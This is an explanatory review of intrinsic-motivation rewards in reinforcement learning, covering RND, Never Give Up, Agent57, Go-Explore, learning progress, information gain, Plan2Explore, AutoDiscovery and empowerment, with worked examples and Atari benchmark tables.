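The target's numbers have no useful meaning and only give the predictor something to learn. A network usually makes smaller errors on images like those it has trained on. Burda and colleagues tested this with handwritten digits. They trained a predictor on many zeros and a varying number of examples of another digit, then measured its error on new images of that second digit. The error fell as the number of training examples of that digit increased.

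That test also bears on the objection that the predictor might learn to copy the target on every possible image, after which nothing would seem new. Ordinary training did not find a perfect copy, even though one exists, since the target itself is one.

The target is deterministic, so it always gives the same output for the same image. This removes one source of the noisy-TV problem. A forward model can never predict which of the television's two pictures will come next, but the RND predictor is given the picture and only has to reproduce the target's output for it. After enough views of both pictures, it can do this for either one, and the agent stops earning reward for watching the television. RND also avoids the errors that come from a model too weak to predict its environment, because the designers can pick a target that the predictor is able to imitate.

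RND can still fail when a screen keeps showing *new* pictures. *Never Give Up* (Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues, 2020) tested it in a maze where every piece of wall changed to one of five random colours at each step. The RND agent learned not to walk into walls, which would have ended the episode, but it didn't learn to explore. It could get an endless supply of unfamiliar images by stepping back and forth between two squares.

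### Keeping score and novelty apart

Burda and colleagues trained their agents with PPO, an algorithm that learns to estimate how much reward will follow from the current state and favours actions that do better than the estimate. The RND agent learns two estimates, one for the game score and one for novelty, and adds them.

This lets the designers treat the end of a game differently for each reward. The novelty estimate includes rewards after "game over", because the agent can still find new rooms in its next game. If the agent dies attempting a risky jump towards a secret room, it only has to play its way back to the same point. The score estimate stops at the end of the game, because otherwise an agent could collect an easy reward near the start, die on purpose and repeat this forever.

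The two rewards can also have different discount factors. The researchers used 0.999 for the score and 0.99 for novelty, so points 500 steps away keep about 61% of their value, while novelty at the same distance keeps less than 1%. Results improved greatly when they raised the score's factor from 0.99 to 0.999, but got worse when they raised the novelty factor as well.

The program normalises both the novelty reward and the images. The size of the prediction error varies between games and shrinks during training, so the program divides the novelty reward by a running estimate of how much the total novelty reward varies. Before an image enters the target and predictor, the program subtracts each pixel's running average, divides by its standard deviation, and clips the result to between −5 and 5. The target's weights never change, so it cannot adapt to very dark or nearly uniform images as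 a normal network could. Without this rescaling, its output might barely differ from one image to the next.

### Montezuma's Revenge and the skulls

The researchers tested RND on six Atari games with sparse rewards. They compared it with plain PPO and with an agent identical to RND except that its bonus came from errors in predicting the next observation. The scores are averages at the end of training, which for most runs took 1.97 billion frames.

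| Agent | Montezuma's Revenge | Venture | Private Eye | Gravitar | Solaris | Pitfall! |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RND | 8,152 | 1,859 | 8,666 | 3,906 | 3,282 | −3 |
| PPO alone | 2,497 | 0 | 105 | 3,426 | 3,387 | 0 |
| Prediction error | 400 | 1,712 | 33 | 3,371 | 3,246 | 0 |
| Best earlier result | 3,700 | 1,813 | 15,806 | 2,209 | 12,380 | 0 |
| Average human | 4,753 | 1,188 | 69,571 | 3,351 | 12,327 | 6,464 |

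As far as the researchers knew, RND was the first method to beat the average human on *Montezuma's Revenge* without human demonstrations or access to the game's internal state. Their best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms and occasionally finished the first level. Even with no reward for points, agents consistently found more than half the rooms, and one run found 21. These agents still scored points, because they had to collect keys, which are worth points, to reach some rooms. However, RND made little difference on *Gravitar* and *Solaris*, and neither RND nor PPO found any positive reward on *Pitfall!*.

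The prediction-error agent did worse than plain PPO on *Montezuma's Revenge* because the game itself contained a version of the noisy television problem. Researchers often add "sticky actions" to stop agents from memorising a fixed sequence of moves. The game then sometimes repeats the previous action instead of carrying out the new one (here, a quarter of the time). An agent at the edge of a room therefore can't predict whether its next step will take it into the neighbouring room, and the prediction-error agent ended up going back and forth between two rooms.

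Once the RND agent had collected all the points it could reliably get, it often stayed near things that could kill it. It jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved in between laser gates, and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues call this behavior "dancing with skulls". They suggest that such moments are hard to reach and therefore rare in the agent's experience, so the predictor remains bad at them. The prediction-error agents in Burda's earlier study avoided death because it sent them back to the familiar start of the game, but a novelty bonus can apparently also make an agent seek out danger, provided that it survives long enough to collect the reward.

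RND did not solve the whole game, partly because the last room of the first level is behind two locked doors. The level has six doors and four keys, and each key works only once, so the agent has to leave two easier doors shut even though opening them would bring an immediate reward. The novelty reward for saving keys was too small to make up for the lost points, and the agent rarely managed the right sequence. Burda and colleagues conclude that RND can handle short-term exploration, such as deciding whether to touch an object, but not plans that extend over a whole level.

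### Never Give Up

RND's reward fades as the predictor improves. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) lists this as one of RND's two serious drawbacks, along with the random network's need for suitable initial weights. The fading matters most when a familiar room leads to an unfamiliar one, because the agent no longer has any reason to return to the familiar room.

Badia and colleagues, at DeepMind, designed the Never Give Up agent so that the reward would never run out. It multiplies two kinds of novelty:

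intrinsic reward = novelty in this episode × lifelong novelty

Like the reachability agent of Savinov and colleagues, the agent empties its memory at the start of each episode. It compares the current observation with the most similar ones in memory and earns a reward of roughly 1/√N, where N measures how many close matches it finds. This is the count-based bonus with a count that restarts every episode. The comparison uses features from an inverse model, as in Pathak's curiosity module, so things the agent cannot influence should affect the reward less.

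The second factor, which comes from RND, is 1 if the RND error is average or below, and rises by 1 for each standard deviation above the average, up to a maximum of 5. The agent therefore receives three times the episode reward for a state whose error is two standard deviations above average. For a room it has entered thousands of times, it still receives the basic episode reward once per episode.

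An agent that is always rewarded for exploring might never focus on scoring points. Never Give Up therefore trains 32 policies in a single network, each with its own β, from 0 to 0.3. The policy with β = 0 plays only for the score, but it benefits from what the others learn because they share network weights. In *Pong*, a version with a single exploratory policy lost badly, averaging −9.4, while the full agent scored 19.6.

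In the maze with changing colours, the new reward led the agent to follow each branch as far as it could and then backtrack. On *Pitfall!* the full agent averaged 8,400 points, the first positive score by a method without demonstrations or hand-made features. On *Montezuma's Revenge* it averaged 10,400, the same as its base agent, R2D2, scored when given an ordinary RND bonus.

A simpler version with one policy and no RND scored higher still on *Pitfall!*, at 15,200. Badia and colleagues offer several possible explanations. Many of the game's rooms look alike, so RND gives little reward for finding another one. The screen also shows a running timer, which makes every image of the same room slightly different. *Pitfall!* is full of dangerous objects, and RND agents tend to linger near them.

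### Agent57 and its bandit

Never Give Up collected the same amount of experience with each of its policies, although some games need far more exploration than others. *Agent57* (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) instead divided the time among its policies using a bandit algorithm, which repeatedly chooses among options whose rewards it doesn't know and learns which ones give the highest rewards.

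Each option is one of 32 combinations of β and a discount factor. At the start of each episode the bandit picks one, the agent plays the whole episode with that policy, and the bandit records the game score. During training the bandit picks at random half the time and otherwise favours the option with the best average score over the last 160 episodes, while giving some preference to options it has rarely tried. The bandit chooses how exploratory the agent is, but the game score determines which choices it repeats. In *Gravitar*, exploratory policies did best early in training and score-seeking ones later, while in *Hero* a high β remained best throughout.

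Agent57 also uses separate networks for the two rewards. A small test shows why this helps. An agent looks for a coin in an empty room, and the episode ends when it finds the coin. A policy trained for the coin reward should walk straight to the coin, while one trained for novelty should avoid it, since taking it ends the episode. Never Give Up had trouble learning both policies in one network when the novelty reward was large, and separate networks made this much easier.

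Agent57 was the first reinforcement-learning agent to beat a standard human benchmark on all 57 games in the usual Atari set. It passed the benchmark on 51 of them within 5 billion frames, but the last, *Skiing*, took 78 billion, or about 41 years of continuous play. Later work reduced the number of frames needed. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) reports that a successor called MEME scored 41,049 points on *Alien* after 200 million frames, while Agent57 scored 3,094 after a billion.

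Rewarding novelty was only part of the reason for this success. A version of R2D2 with no intrinsic reward, whose bandit adjusted only the discount factor, beat the benchmark on 54 games, three more than Never Give Up. *Skiing* gives its reward only at the end of a run, and R2D2 could beat the benchmark there just by using a high discount factor. The intrinsic reward seems to have mattered most in a few games where an agent needs hundreds of correct actions to get any points.

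### Go-Explore: return first, then explore

*Go-Explore* (2019) identifies two failures of intrinsic motivation, one of which it calls detachment. Suppose an agent in a forked corridor explores part of the left branch and then happens to spend a long time in the right one. By the time it finishes there, it has used up the bonus near the fork and may have forgotten how to reach the unexplored end of the left branch.

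The other failure is derailment, in which the agent's own exploration stops it from getting back to a promising place. An agent in the marsh that knows the path but makes a random move 10% of the time takes each step correctly with probability 0.925. It gets through 18 known steps about one time in four, but it would get through 100 only about once in 2,400 attempts.

Go-Explore deals with both by keeping an archive of places it has reached and the best known route to each. It picks a place from the archive, returns there without exploring on the way, explores from there, and adds anything new to the archive. This is close to what the ideal agent in the marsh did when it always walked back to its farthest square before guessing.

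When states are images, the agent again needs a rule for what counts as the same place. In *First return, then explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020) shrank each image to a coarse greyscale version and treated images whose shrunken versions were identical as one "cell". Their program returned to a cell by restoring a saved state of the game, then took 100 random actions, usually repeating the previous one. The resulting list of moves works only if the game behaves exactly as before, so in a second phase they trained a policy using those moves as demonstrations, with sticky actions switched on.

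The resulting policies averaged 43,791 on *Montezuma's Revenge*, compared with 11,618 for the best earlier result under the same rules. On *Pitfall!* they averaged 6,954, slightly above the human average. The researchers then defined the cells by hand, using the player's room and position and, in *Montezuma's Revenge*, the level and the keys held. With these cells, the average on *Montezuma's Revenge* rose about 40-fold to 1,731,645, above the human world record of 1.2 million. This version of Go-Explore has no novelty reward. It adds cells to the archive based on their novelty, but people define what counts as novel.

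Restoring a saved state is a considerable advantage that a robot in a real kitchen wouldn't have. Ecoffet and colleagues also built a version that instead learns a policy for returning to states, and it still averaged 97,728 points on *Montezuma's Revenge*. But they tested this version only with the hand-defined cells.

The best evidence for derailment comes from a simulated robot arm that had to put an object on a particular shelf. Go-Explore solved the task. An agent with a count-based bonus and the same cells never earned the task's reward, even with 50 times as much experience, and never learned to grasp the object reliably. Both methods defined novelty the same way, so the difference in results must come from how they used it, although Go-Explore's use of saved states was part of that.

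Ecoffet and colleagues also dispute the comparison with Agent57, which appeared at about the same time. They point out that Agent57's tests lacked sticky actions and were therefore easier than the accepted standard.

### Do the bonuses work in other games?

Most of these methods became known for their results on *Montezuma's Revenge*, but their inventors used different learning algorithms and amounts of training. In *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019), Taïga, Fedus and colleagues added several bonuses to the same agent, Rainbow, and trained every version for 200 million frames. They tuned the bonuses on *Montezuma's Revenge*, then tested them on other games. For comparison, they included ε-greedy exploration, in which the agent takes a random action a small fraction of the time.

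The bonuses clearly helped on *Montezuma's Revenge*, where pseudo-counts, the oldest of them, reached about 5,000 points and matched the newer methods. But on five of the six games in the hard set, the bonuses did no better than ε-greedy, which scored much higher than they did on *Gravitar*. On games where exploration is easy, pseudo-counts usually lowered the score, while RND and Pathak's module matched ε-greedy. Taïga and colleagues suggest that earlier progress on the hard games may have come from better learning algorithms rather than the bonuses.

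The test wasn't entirely fair to RND, because it used the basic bonus without the original paper's other techniques and about a tenth as many frames. But the *Never Give Up* results show a similar pattern with far more training. After 35 billion frames, adding RND to R2D2 raised its score on *Montezuma's Revenge* from 2,300 to 10,400, but lowered it from 32,500 to 19,500 on *Private Eye* and from 6,000 to 4,300 on *Solaris*. So a novelty bonus can help a lot in one game and hurt in another, and success on *Montezuma's Revenge* is a poor guide to its effect on other games.

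### Novelty bonuses in 2025 and 2026

One weakness of RND is that its bonus depends partly on how hard the random target is to copy for a given image, so two equally unfamiliar states can earn different bonuses. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) tries to make the bonus more consistent by drawing the target's output from a normal distribution and calculating the bonus from statistics of the result. Its analysis assumes that the distributions for different states are independent. The paper acknowledges that this may not hold in practice, since one network produces all of them and similar states may get similar distributions.

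The older methods also remain standard references. Rifaki's *Exploration in Reinforcement Learning Reading List* (Stanford, last updated August 2026) names ten key papers, all from 2020 or earlier, including those on pseudo-counts, RND, Never Give Up and Go-Explore. One person's reading list is weak evidence that the field has slowed down. RND was still in the best-performing family of rewards in Keller and colleagues' 2026 comparison.

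## Rewarding an agent for what it learns

Prediction error and novelty are indirect measures of learning. An agent's errors can stay high after it has learned all it can, and a novelty bonus falls with repeated visits whether or not the agent learned anything from them. Schmidhuber's 1991 system rewarded changes in the reliability of its world model's predictions, and later researchers developed this idea into several rewards for learning.

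### A light, a pattern and a coin

Suppose an agent can watch one of three things: a light that is always on, a lamp that repeats a fixed sequence of ten ons and offs, or a fair coin that somebody keeps flipping. Before each look, it estimates the chance of "on" or "heads" as (times on or heads + 1) / (looks + 2), which starts at ½. For the lamp, it keeps a separate estimate for each of the ten steps.

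Prediction error is the squared difference between the estimate and the outcome, where on is 1 and off is 0. On the first look at the light, the error is (1 − ½)² = 0.25.

Learning progress is how much a look reduces the agent's expected error next time. After one look at the light, the estimate rises from ½ to ⅔ and the expected error falls from 0.25 to 0.111, so the progress is 0.139.

Information gain is the distance that a look moves the agent's beliefs. The agent doesn't know the coin is fair, so it needs a belief about θ, the chance of heads. At first it treats every value of θ from 0 to 1 as equally likely, which means that its belief has a density of 1 everywhere. After one head, Bayes' rule changes the density to 2θ, which favours high values. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the difference between the new belief and the old one:

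information gain = ∫ new(θ) ln[new(θ) / old(θ)] dθ = ∫₀¹ 2θ ln(2θ) dθ = ln 2 − ½ ≈ 0.19 nats

A nat is a unit of information equal to about 1.44 bits. The second flip moves the belief by 0.07 nats if it matches the first and by 0.27 if it differs, for an average of 0.17 with a fair coin. Later flips move the belief less and less on average.

This table gives all three rewards at three points, assuming that the coin's earlier flips split evenly between heads and tails:

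| Reward | Look | Constant light | Repeating pattern | Fair coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 1st | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| | 11th | 0.007 | 0.111 | 0.250 |
| | 101st | 0.000 | 0.007 | 0.250 |
| Learning progress | 1st | 0.139 | 0.139 | −0.028 |
| | 11th | 0.001 | 0.049 | −0.001 |
| | 101st | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.000 |
| Information gain (nats) | 1st | 0.193 | 0.193 | 0.193 |
| | 11th | 0.004 | 0.072 | 0.040 |
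| | 101st | 0.000 | 0.004 | 0.005 |

An agent rewarded for prediction error ends up watching the coin forever, while one rewarded for learning progress soon leaves the light, stays longer with the pattern, and has no reason to watch the coin. The first flip even makes the second agent's predictions slightly worse, because it moves the estimated chance of heads away from ½, the correct value.

The same flip earns the full 0.193 nats of information gain because it changes the agent's beliefs about the coin, whether or not the agent's predictions improve. The coin's reward then shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of observations, while the light's shrinks in proportion to 1/N². By the 101st observation, the coin is slightly more rewarding than the light, though both rewards are small. An information-seeking agent therefore loses interest in randomness, but more slowly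 than in things it can predict perfectly.

### The Playground Experiment

The learning-progress figures for the coin depend on knowing that it is fair. A real agent has to estimate its progress by comparing recent errors with older ones, which can mislead it. If it watches the coin for a while and then turns to the light, its error drops from 0.25 to almost zero, which looks like rapid learning. The agent could collect this reward indefinitely by switching between the two.

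Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007), in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, dealt with this by comparing errors only within similar situations. In their Playground Experiment, they put a Sony robot dog on a baby's play mat with some toys. The robot could turn its head, bash with a paw, or crouch and bite. Its sensors registered whether it could see an object, had something in its mouth, or had something swinging in front of it.

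The robot's sensorimotor space is all the combinations of what it can sense and what it can do. The program starts with this space as a single region and stores an example every time the robot acts. When a region has collected enough examples, the program splits it in two so that the outcomes within each part are as similar as possible. Each region has its own predictor and record of errors. The robot usually performs the action in the region where error has recently fallen the most, and sometimes acts at random. If the light and the coin were in separate regions, switching between them would no longer look like progress.

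The robot began with random movements. It then concentrated on one kind of action at a time, such as biting, and tried it in all directions, whether or not a toy was there. It matched actions to objects only later, biting the toy it could bite and bashing the hanging toy it could set swinging.

Nobody programmed this order, so the robot had considerable control over which experience it learned from. However, the researchers had given it three ready-made actions and sensors for exactly the events those actions could cause, so it had only a few things to discover. Oudeyer and others later used learning progress to choose goals instead of single actions.

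Even with regions, an agent can measure progress that is only chance. Suppose a different coin lands heads 80% of the time and the agent already knows this. Its squared error is 0.04 for each head and 0.64 for each tail. If it gets four tails in ten flips and then one tail in the next ten, its average error falls from 0.28 to 0.10. This apparent progress of 0.18 is larger than any of the learning-progress figures in the table, but the agent has learned nothing. Averaging over more flips reduces these errors, but it also makes the agent slower to notice real progress.

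An agent can also make the opposite mistake and give up on something it could learn. During the first ten looks at the repeating lamp, every step is new and every error is 0.25, so an agent that compares the last five errors with the previous five measures no progress. It may leave just before its predictions start to improve. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* reports a recent case involving WorldLLM, a system that uses a language model to form theories about its environment. WorldLLM worked best with plain prediction error, and a version with learning progress did worse because progress was difficult to estimate.

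### Compression progress

Schmidhuber later expressed learning progress in terms of data compression. A program that can predict its observations can store them in less space, because it only has to record what it would have got wrong. His reward is the space that an improvement in the model saves:

compression progress = bits to store the history with the old model − bits to store it with the new model

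Suppose the agent has looked at the repeating lamp 100 times without noticing the repetition, and has stored each look as one bit. Its model then improves, and it can store the same looks in perhaps 20 bits, as the ten-step sequence and an instruction to repeat it. Its reward is the 80 bits saved. The next hundred looks bring almost no reward, since the new model already predicts them. A hundred flips of a fair coin take about 100 bits to store under any model, so the coin brings no lasting reward.

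Both terms in the formula measure the same history, so an agent can't appear to make progress just by moving from the coin to the light. The drawback is that the program has to recalculate the length of the whole history each time the model changes, which takes longer as the history grows.

Schmidhuber's 2008 paper *Driven by Compression Progress* also proposes that the principle explains beauty, art, music and jokes. This is a much larger claim than saying the principle helps a program explore, and success at exploration wouldn't establish it.

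### Information gain in a neural network

The coin has only one unknown, θ, so updating the agent's belief takes one line of algebra. A neural network may have thousands of weights, and an exact update would require a sum over every possible combination of them. Houthooft, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *VIME*, used an approximation that makes the calculation practical. The name stands for Variational Information Maximizing Exploration, and the total reward is

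total reward = extrinsic reward + η × KL(new belief ‖ old belief)

The beliefs are about the weights of the agent's world model, and η sets the strength of its curiosity. Each weight is described by a bell curve, with an average and a spread, instead of a single value, which makes the model a Bayesian neural network. The divergence is then a sum over the weights. If an observation moves one weight's average by one standard deviation and leaves its spread unchanged, that weight contributes ½ nat. A shift of the same absolute size contributes more if the agent was more certain of the weight beforehand.

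After every action, the program estimates how far the latest observation would change these averages and spreads, and computes the reward from this estimate. It trains the world model separately, at intervals, on a large store of past observations. In a small demonstration, the researchers gave a network data unlike any it had been trained on. The divergence jumped, then shrank as the network learned to fit them.

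Houthooft and colleagues tested VIME on simulated control tasks with sparse rewards, such as getting a car out of a valley, swinging a pole upright, and making a two-legged "cheetah" run forward. Agents that explored by adding random noise to their movements almost never reached the goals. Agents with a prediction-error reward also did poorly, while agents using VIME reached the goals in most runs. None of these tasks has a source of randomness like the television, so information gain probably has some advantage besides resisting noise.

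If the approximation is perfect, compression progress is the same divergence as VIME's reward, but with the old and new beliefs swapped. For the first coin flip, this gives 1 − ln 2, or about 0.31 nats, instead of 0.19. The two values are almost equal when each observation changes the beliefs only a little, and the researchers found no significant difference between the two rewards in their experiments.

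A 2024 review, *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications*, notes that Bayesian neural networks make the method computationally complex. It also reports results for SimHash, a much simpler method that counts visits to groups of similar states. SimHash matched VIME on the car task, beat it on a harder task in which a swimming robot collects objects, and did worse on the cheetah task.

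These rewards are harder to compare with novelty bonuses on *Montezuma's Revenge*, the most famous test of exploration. Aubret and colleagues list scores on the game for many prediction-error and novelty methods, but none for the methods they classify under learning progress or information gain about a world model, such as VIME.

### Plan2Explore and disagreement between models

An agent can estimate information gain with less computation by training several models on the same experience and measuring how much their predictions differ. The models start with different random weights and process the data in different orders, so their predictions usually differ in unfamiliar situations. As the models train on a situation, their predictions converge.

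Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020), in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, built an agent called Plan2Explore around this idea. It uses five small networks, each of which predicts the features of the next image. The intrinsic reward is the variance of their predictions:

disagreement = (1 / (K − 1)) × Σ (μₖ − μ′)²

Here K is the number of models, μₖ is the prediction of one model, and μ′ is the average prediction. Suppose five models give the coin a 20%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 80% chance of heads. Their variance is 0.05. After more flips, the predictions might narrow to 48%, 49%, 50%, 51% and 52%, which reduces the variance to 0.00025. Each model's squared error is still about 0.25, but the predictions are now nearly the same, so watching the coin brings almost no reward.

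Disagreement can be used in place of information gain because information gain equals the total uncertainty about the next observation minus the part that comes from randomness. Before the first flip of the coin, the total uncertainty is ln 2, or 0.693 nats. If the agent knew θ, the outcome would still be uncertain by half a nat on average, which leaves ln 2 − ½ for the agent to learn. After 100 evenly split flips, the total is still 0.693, but randomness accounts for 0.688 of it. Sekar and colleagues assume that the random part is the same everywhere, so maximising information gain means finding places where the models' predictions are far apart.

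Plan2Explore also lets the agent compute its reward before it reaches a place. Pathak's curious agent discovers that a place is surprising only after getting there, and by then the place is already less surprising. Plan2Explore trains its exploration policy on sequences of events that its world model predicts, so the agent can head for a place it has never visited when its five models make different predictions about what is there.

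Sekar and colleagues tested the agent on 20 simulated movement tasks with only camera images as input. The agent first explored without task reward. The researchers then gave it a reward function for a task such as walking, and it trained a new policy entirely inside the world model. Without further experience of the task, this policy nearly matched Dreamer, an agent of the same basic design that had received the task reward throughout. It did better than Dreamer at making a one-legged robot hop.

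In a second test, Dreamer learned to make the simulated cheetah run forward. The researchers then used its experience to train policies for running backward and for flipping in either direction, but these did about as badly as policies based on random exploration. Plan2Explore's experience worked well for all four tasks. An agent that chooses experience to improve its own model can therefore learn things its operator later finds useful, at least when the operator wants different movements from the same body.

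The five networks are small and add little computation. Most of the computation goes into training the world model on images and then training policies on its predictions. The researchers chose what the networks predict after trying three alternatives, and they multiplied the reward by 10,000 because this improved results in some environments.

### Information gain compared and combined with other rewards

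The simulation study by Gruaz and colleagues shows what information gain can do when it doesn't have to be approximated. Their agents moved between numbered states in small artificial worlds and kept exact counts of what followed each action. In most of the comparison, the worlds had 100 states arranged as corridors and rooms. Some rooms were easy to end up in, and in others the agent's actions had partly random results.

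Across 135 kinds of world, agents that sought information gain were the best on average at finding every state and building an accurate model. Agents that sought surprise tended to stay in the random rooms after they had learned enough about the rest. But information-seeking agents tried every available action, so in worlds with many one-way routes into the same room, they kept ending up there. Agents that sought novelty discovered states faster in those worlds and, in general, visited all the states more evenly. An equal mixture of information gain and novelty came close to the best result on every measure.

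Recent work has also combined information gain with ordinary task rewards. In *MaxInfoRL* (2024), Sukhija, Coros and colleagues add an estimate of information gain, based on disagreement, to standard algorithms that explore by keeping their actions partly random. The agent then favors actions it should learn from, rather than just varying its actions at random. The program also adjusts the weight of the information bonus during training, so the designers don't have to tune it for each task.

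Information gain treats every unknown fact as equally worth learning. A robot may therefore spend as long finding out how its arm moves through empty air as learning to open a drawer. *SENSEI* (Sancaktar, Gumbsch and colleagues, 2025) uses a foundation model, a large model trained on broad collections of text and images, to direct the robot towards things that people would probably care about. The foundation model compares pairs of images from earlier exploration and picks the more interesting image in each pair. A smaller network learns from these choices to score how interesting a situation is. The agent is rewarded for reaching situations that score highly and situations where its models' predictions disagree.

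The agent still selects its experience, but an outside foundation model scores how interesting that experience is, using preferences learned largely from human data. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* points out that SENSEI's measure of what is interesting is fixed before exploration begins. If the model gives an important discovery a low score, the agent cannot revise it.

Robotics researchers still use world models as a source of curiosity. *Learning to See through Action*, published in October 2026, lists VIME and Plan2Explore among earlier examples. It describes a system in which a world model's curiosity signal helps a robot collect images for training its vision. The researchers judge the system mainly by how well the vision model reconstructs images it has not seen.

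### AutoDiscovery and surprising hypotheses

The same measure can direct a search through hypotheses. In *AutoDiscovery*, Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025) gave a language model a scientific dataset without a research question and let it choose hypotheses to test. The system is not a reinforcement-learning agent like the others, because the reward only determines where the search goes next and is not used to train a policy.

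For each hypothesis, the system designs an experiment on the data, writes and runs the code, and analyses the results. To measure the model's belief beforehand, it asks the model 30 times whether the hypothesis is true and treats the answers like flips of a coin of unknown bias. It then shows the model the results and asks another 30 times. The Bayesian surprise is the KL divergence from the belief based on the first 30 answers to the belief based on all 60. This is the same quantity as the information gain from the coin.

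Suppose the model answers "true" 24 times before the experiment and 3 times after it. The average belief falls from 78% to 45%, and the surprise is about 7.6 nats. The system counts a result as a discovery only if the average belief crosses 50%, and the search then receives a reward of 1, however large the surprise. A change from 95% to 60% therefore brings no reward.

The researchers combine the two sets of answers with a formula because the language model doesn't do it reliably by itself. GPT-4o, the model in the main experiments, started with a 96% belief that health is a strong predictor of lifespan. After it was given 25 statements in favour and 25 against, its belief dropped to 51%, as if the initial belief had no effect on the result.

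The hypotheses form a tree, and each new one builds on earlier results on its branch. Monte Carlo tree search, a method also used in game-playing programs, favours branches that have produced many surprises but gives a bonus to branches it has rarely tried. Agarwal and colleagues compared it with several other ways of generating hypotheses, including always continuing from the most surprising hypothesis. Each method could test 500 hypotheses on each of 21 datasets, from fields such as biology and economics.

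AutoDiscovery found 5% to 29% more surprising results than the other methods and came first on 17 of the datasets. But when the researchers replaced GPT-4o with o4-mini, a model trained to reason at greater length, the tree search did no better than always continuing from the most surprising result. The tree search's advantage may therefore depend on which language model generates the hypotheses.

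The researchers also asked people with advanced degrees in science, mathematics or engineering to judge hypotheses from four of the datasets. They compared Bayesian surprise with three rewards that came from asking the language model directly whether a hypothesis was surprising, interesting or useful:

| Reward for the search | Human surprise | Human interest | Human usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
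| Bayesian surprise | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Asking whether it is surprising | 0.11 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Asking whether it is interesting | 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Asking whether it is useful | 0.21 | 0.73 | 0.78 |

The first column is good evidence that a measured change of belief predicts human surprise much better than the model's own assessment does. The other two columns vary little, so people found the surprising hypotheses about as interesting and useful as the rest. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that interest and usefulness are too subjective to guide such a search. Another possible explanation is that surprising hypotheses are no more worth knowing than others.

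Searching for surprises in a limited dataset is also risky. If an analyst tests 500 false hypotheses at the usual 5% threshold, about 25 will appear true by chance, and a search for surprises will tend to pick these out. Most of AutoDiscovery's surprises were effects that the language model predicted but the data didn't support. This can happen because a dataset is too small, and one of the example analyses uses data from only 80 brain donors. The researchers checked 175 experiments on one dataset and judged about 98% to be valid and faithfully carried out, but this doesn't show that the findings would hold in new data. They also warn that the language model sometimes invents variables that aren't in the dataset.

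Each hypothesis takes about 75 seconds on average, so testing 500 one after another would take more than ten hours. By comparison, a conventional program the researchers wrote examined up to a million subsets of a dataset in under ten minutes, but it could run only simple statistical tests.

AutoDiscovery chooses its questions more freely than any other system in this section, although people supply the datasets. But it retains very little of what it finds. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* notes that the results stay in the search tree and don't update the language model. A new search of the same data would therefore begin with the same beliefs and could count the same results as surprises again.

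## Rewarding an agent for control over its surroundings

An agent rewarded for surprise, novelty or learning gets little reward from a place once it knows the place well. An agent can instead earn reward for being where its actions make a difference, however familiar the place is. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, called this kind of control empowerment. Their advice to an agent with nothing particular to do was "keep your options open". They compared empowerment to the number of moves open to a player in the board game Othello, and to money, which is useful even to somebody who hasn't decided what to buy.

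### Control measured in bits

Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing tells you about another. Empowerment is the largest possible mutual information between an agent's actions and what its sensors register afterwards:

empowerment = max I(A; S′) = max [H(S′) − H(S′ | A)]

Here A is a sequence of n actions and S′ is the sensor reading after the last one. H(S′) is the uncertainty about that reading for somebody who doesn't know the actions, and H(S′ | A) is the uncertainty that remains for somebody who does. The maximum covers every way the agent could choose its actions, so empowerment measures what the agent could do from a given state, whatever it actually does. (The converse quantity, plasticity, measures how far observations influence actions.)

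In a deterministic world, each sequence of actions has exactly one outcome, so H(S′ | A) is zero. H(S′) is largest when all reachable outcomes are equally likely, which the agent can arrange by choosing its actions with the right probabilities. With M reachable outcomes, H(S′) is then log₂ M bits. Empowerment in a deterministic world is therefore the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach.

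Suppose an agent on a grid can move north, south, east or west, or stay where it is, and a move into a wall leaves it in place. One action ahead, its empowerment is:

| Position | Squares it can reach | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Open square | 5 | log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits |
| Beside one wall | 4 | log₂ 4 = 2.00 bits |
| Corner | 3 | log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits |
| Dead end | 2 | log₂ 2 = 1.00 bit |
| Sealed cell | 1 | log₂ 1 = 0 bits |

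The agent in the sealed cell still has five actions, but they all have the same result, so it has no empowerment. An agent also has no empowerment on ice so slippery that it slides in a random direction whatever it does, even though it may end up on any of several squares.

For the same reason, a television that changes its picture at random gives the agent no empowerment. But if the agent has a working remote control and can pick any of 100 channels, it has log₂ 100 ≈ 6.64 bits of control, almost three times as much as on an open square. An agent rewarded for empowerment might therefore stay where it can use the remote.

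The agent would also have no reason to stop. The empowerment of a state depends on the world and on the agent's sensors and actions, so unlike a novelty bonus, it doesn't fall with repeated visits. The reward can change while the agent is learning what its actions do, but once its world model is accurate, the reward is as fixed as the coin in the marsh.

### Boxes, mazes and predators

On an empty grid, an agent can reach 13 squares in two steps and 61 in five. Klyubin and colleagues calculated how adding a box changes the five-step figure. A box that the agent can't move blocks some of its routes, so next to the box it can reach only about 58 squares. If the agent can push the box and sense where it is, its empowerment rises to as much as 7.79 bits, or about 221 different combinations of its own position and the box's. If it can push the box but not sense it, the figure goes back to 61 everywhere,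 because its sensors don't register where the box is. An agent that maximises empowerment would therefore go to a movable box that it can sense, even though nobody has rewarded it for finding boxes.

In a maze of 100 squares, the agent's empowerment tended to be highest in the squares with the shortest average distance to all the others, even though the calculation looked only ten steps ahead. The researchers also proposed a way to include predators. Once something eats the agent, all its actions have the same effect, so its empowerment is zero. An empowerment-seeking agent would therefore avoid death to keep its control, whereas Burda's curious agents avoided it because restarting returned them to a part of the game they could already predict.

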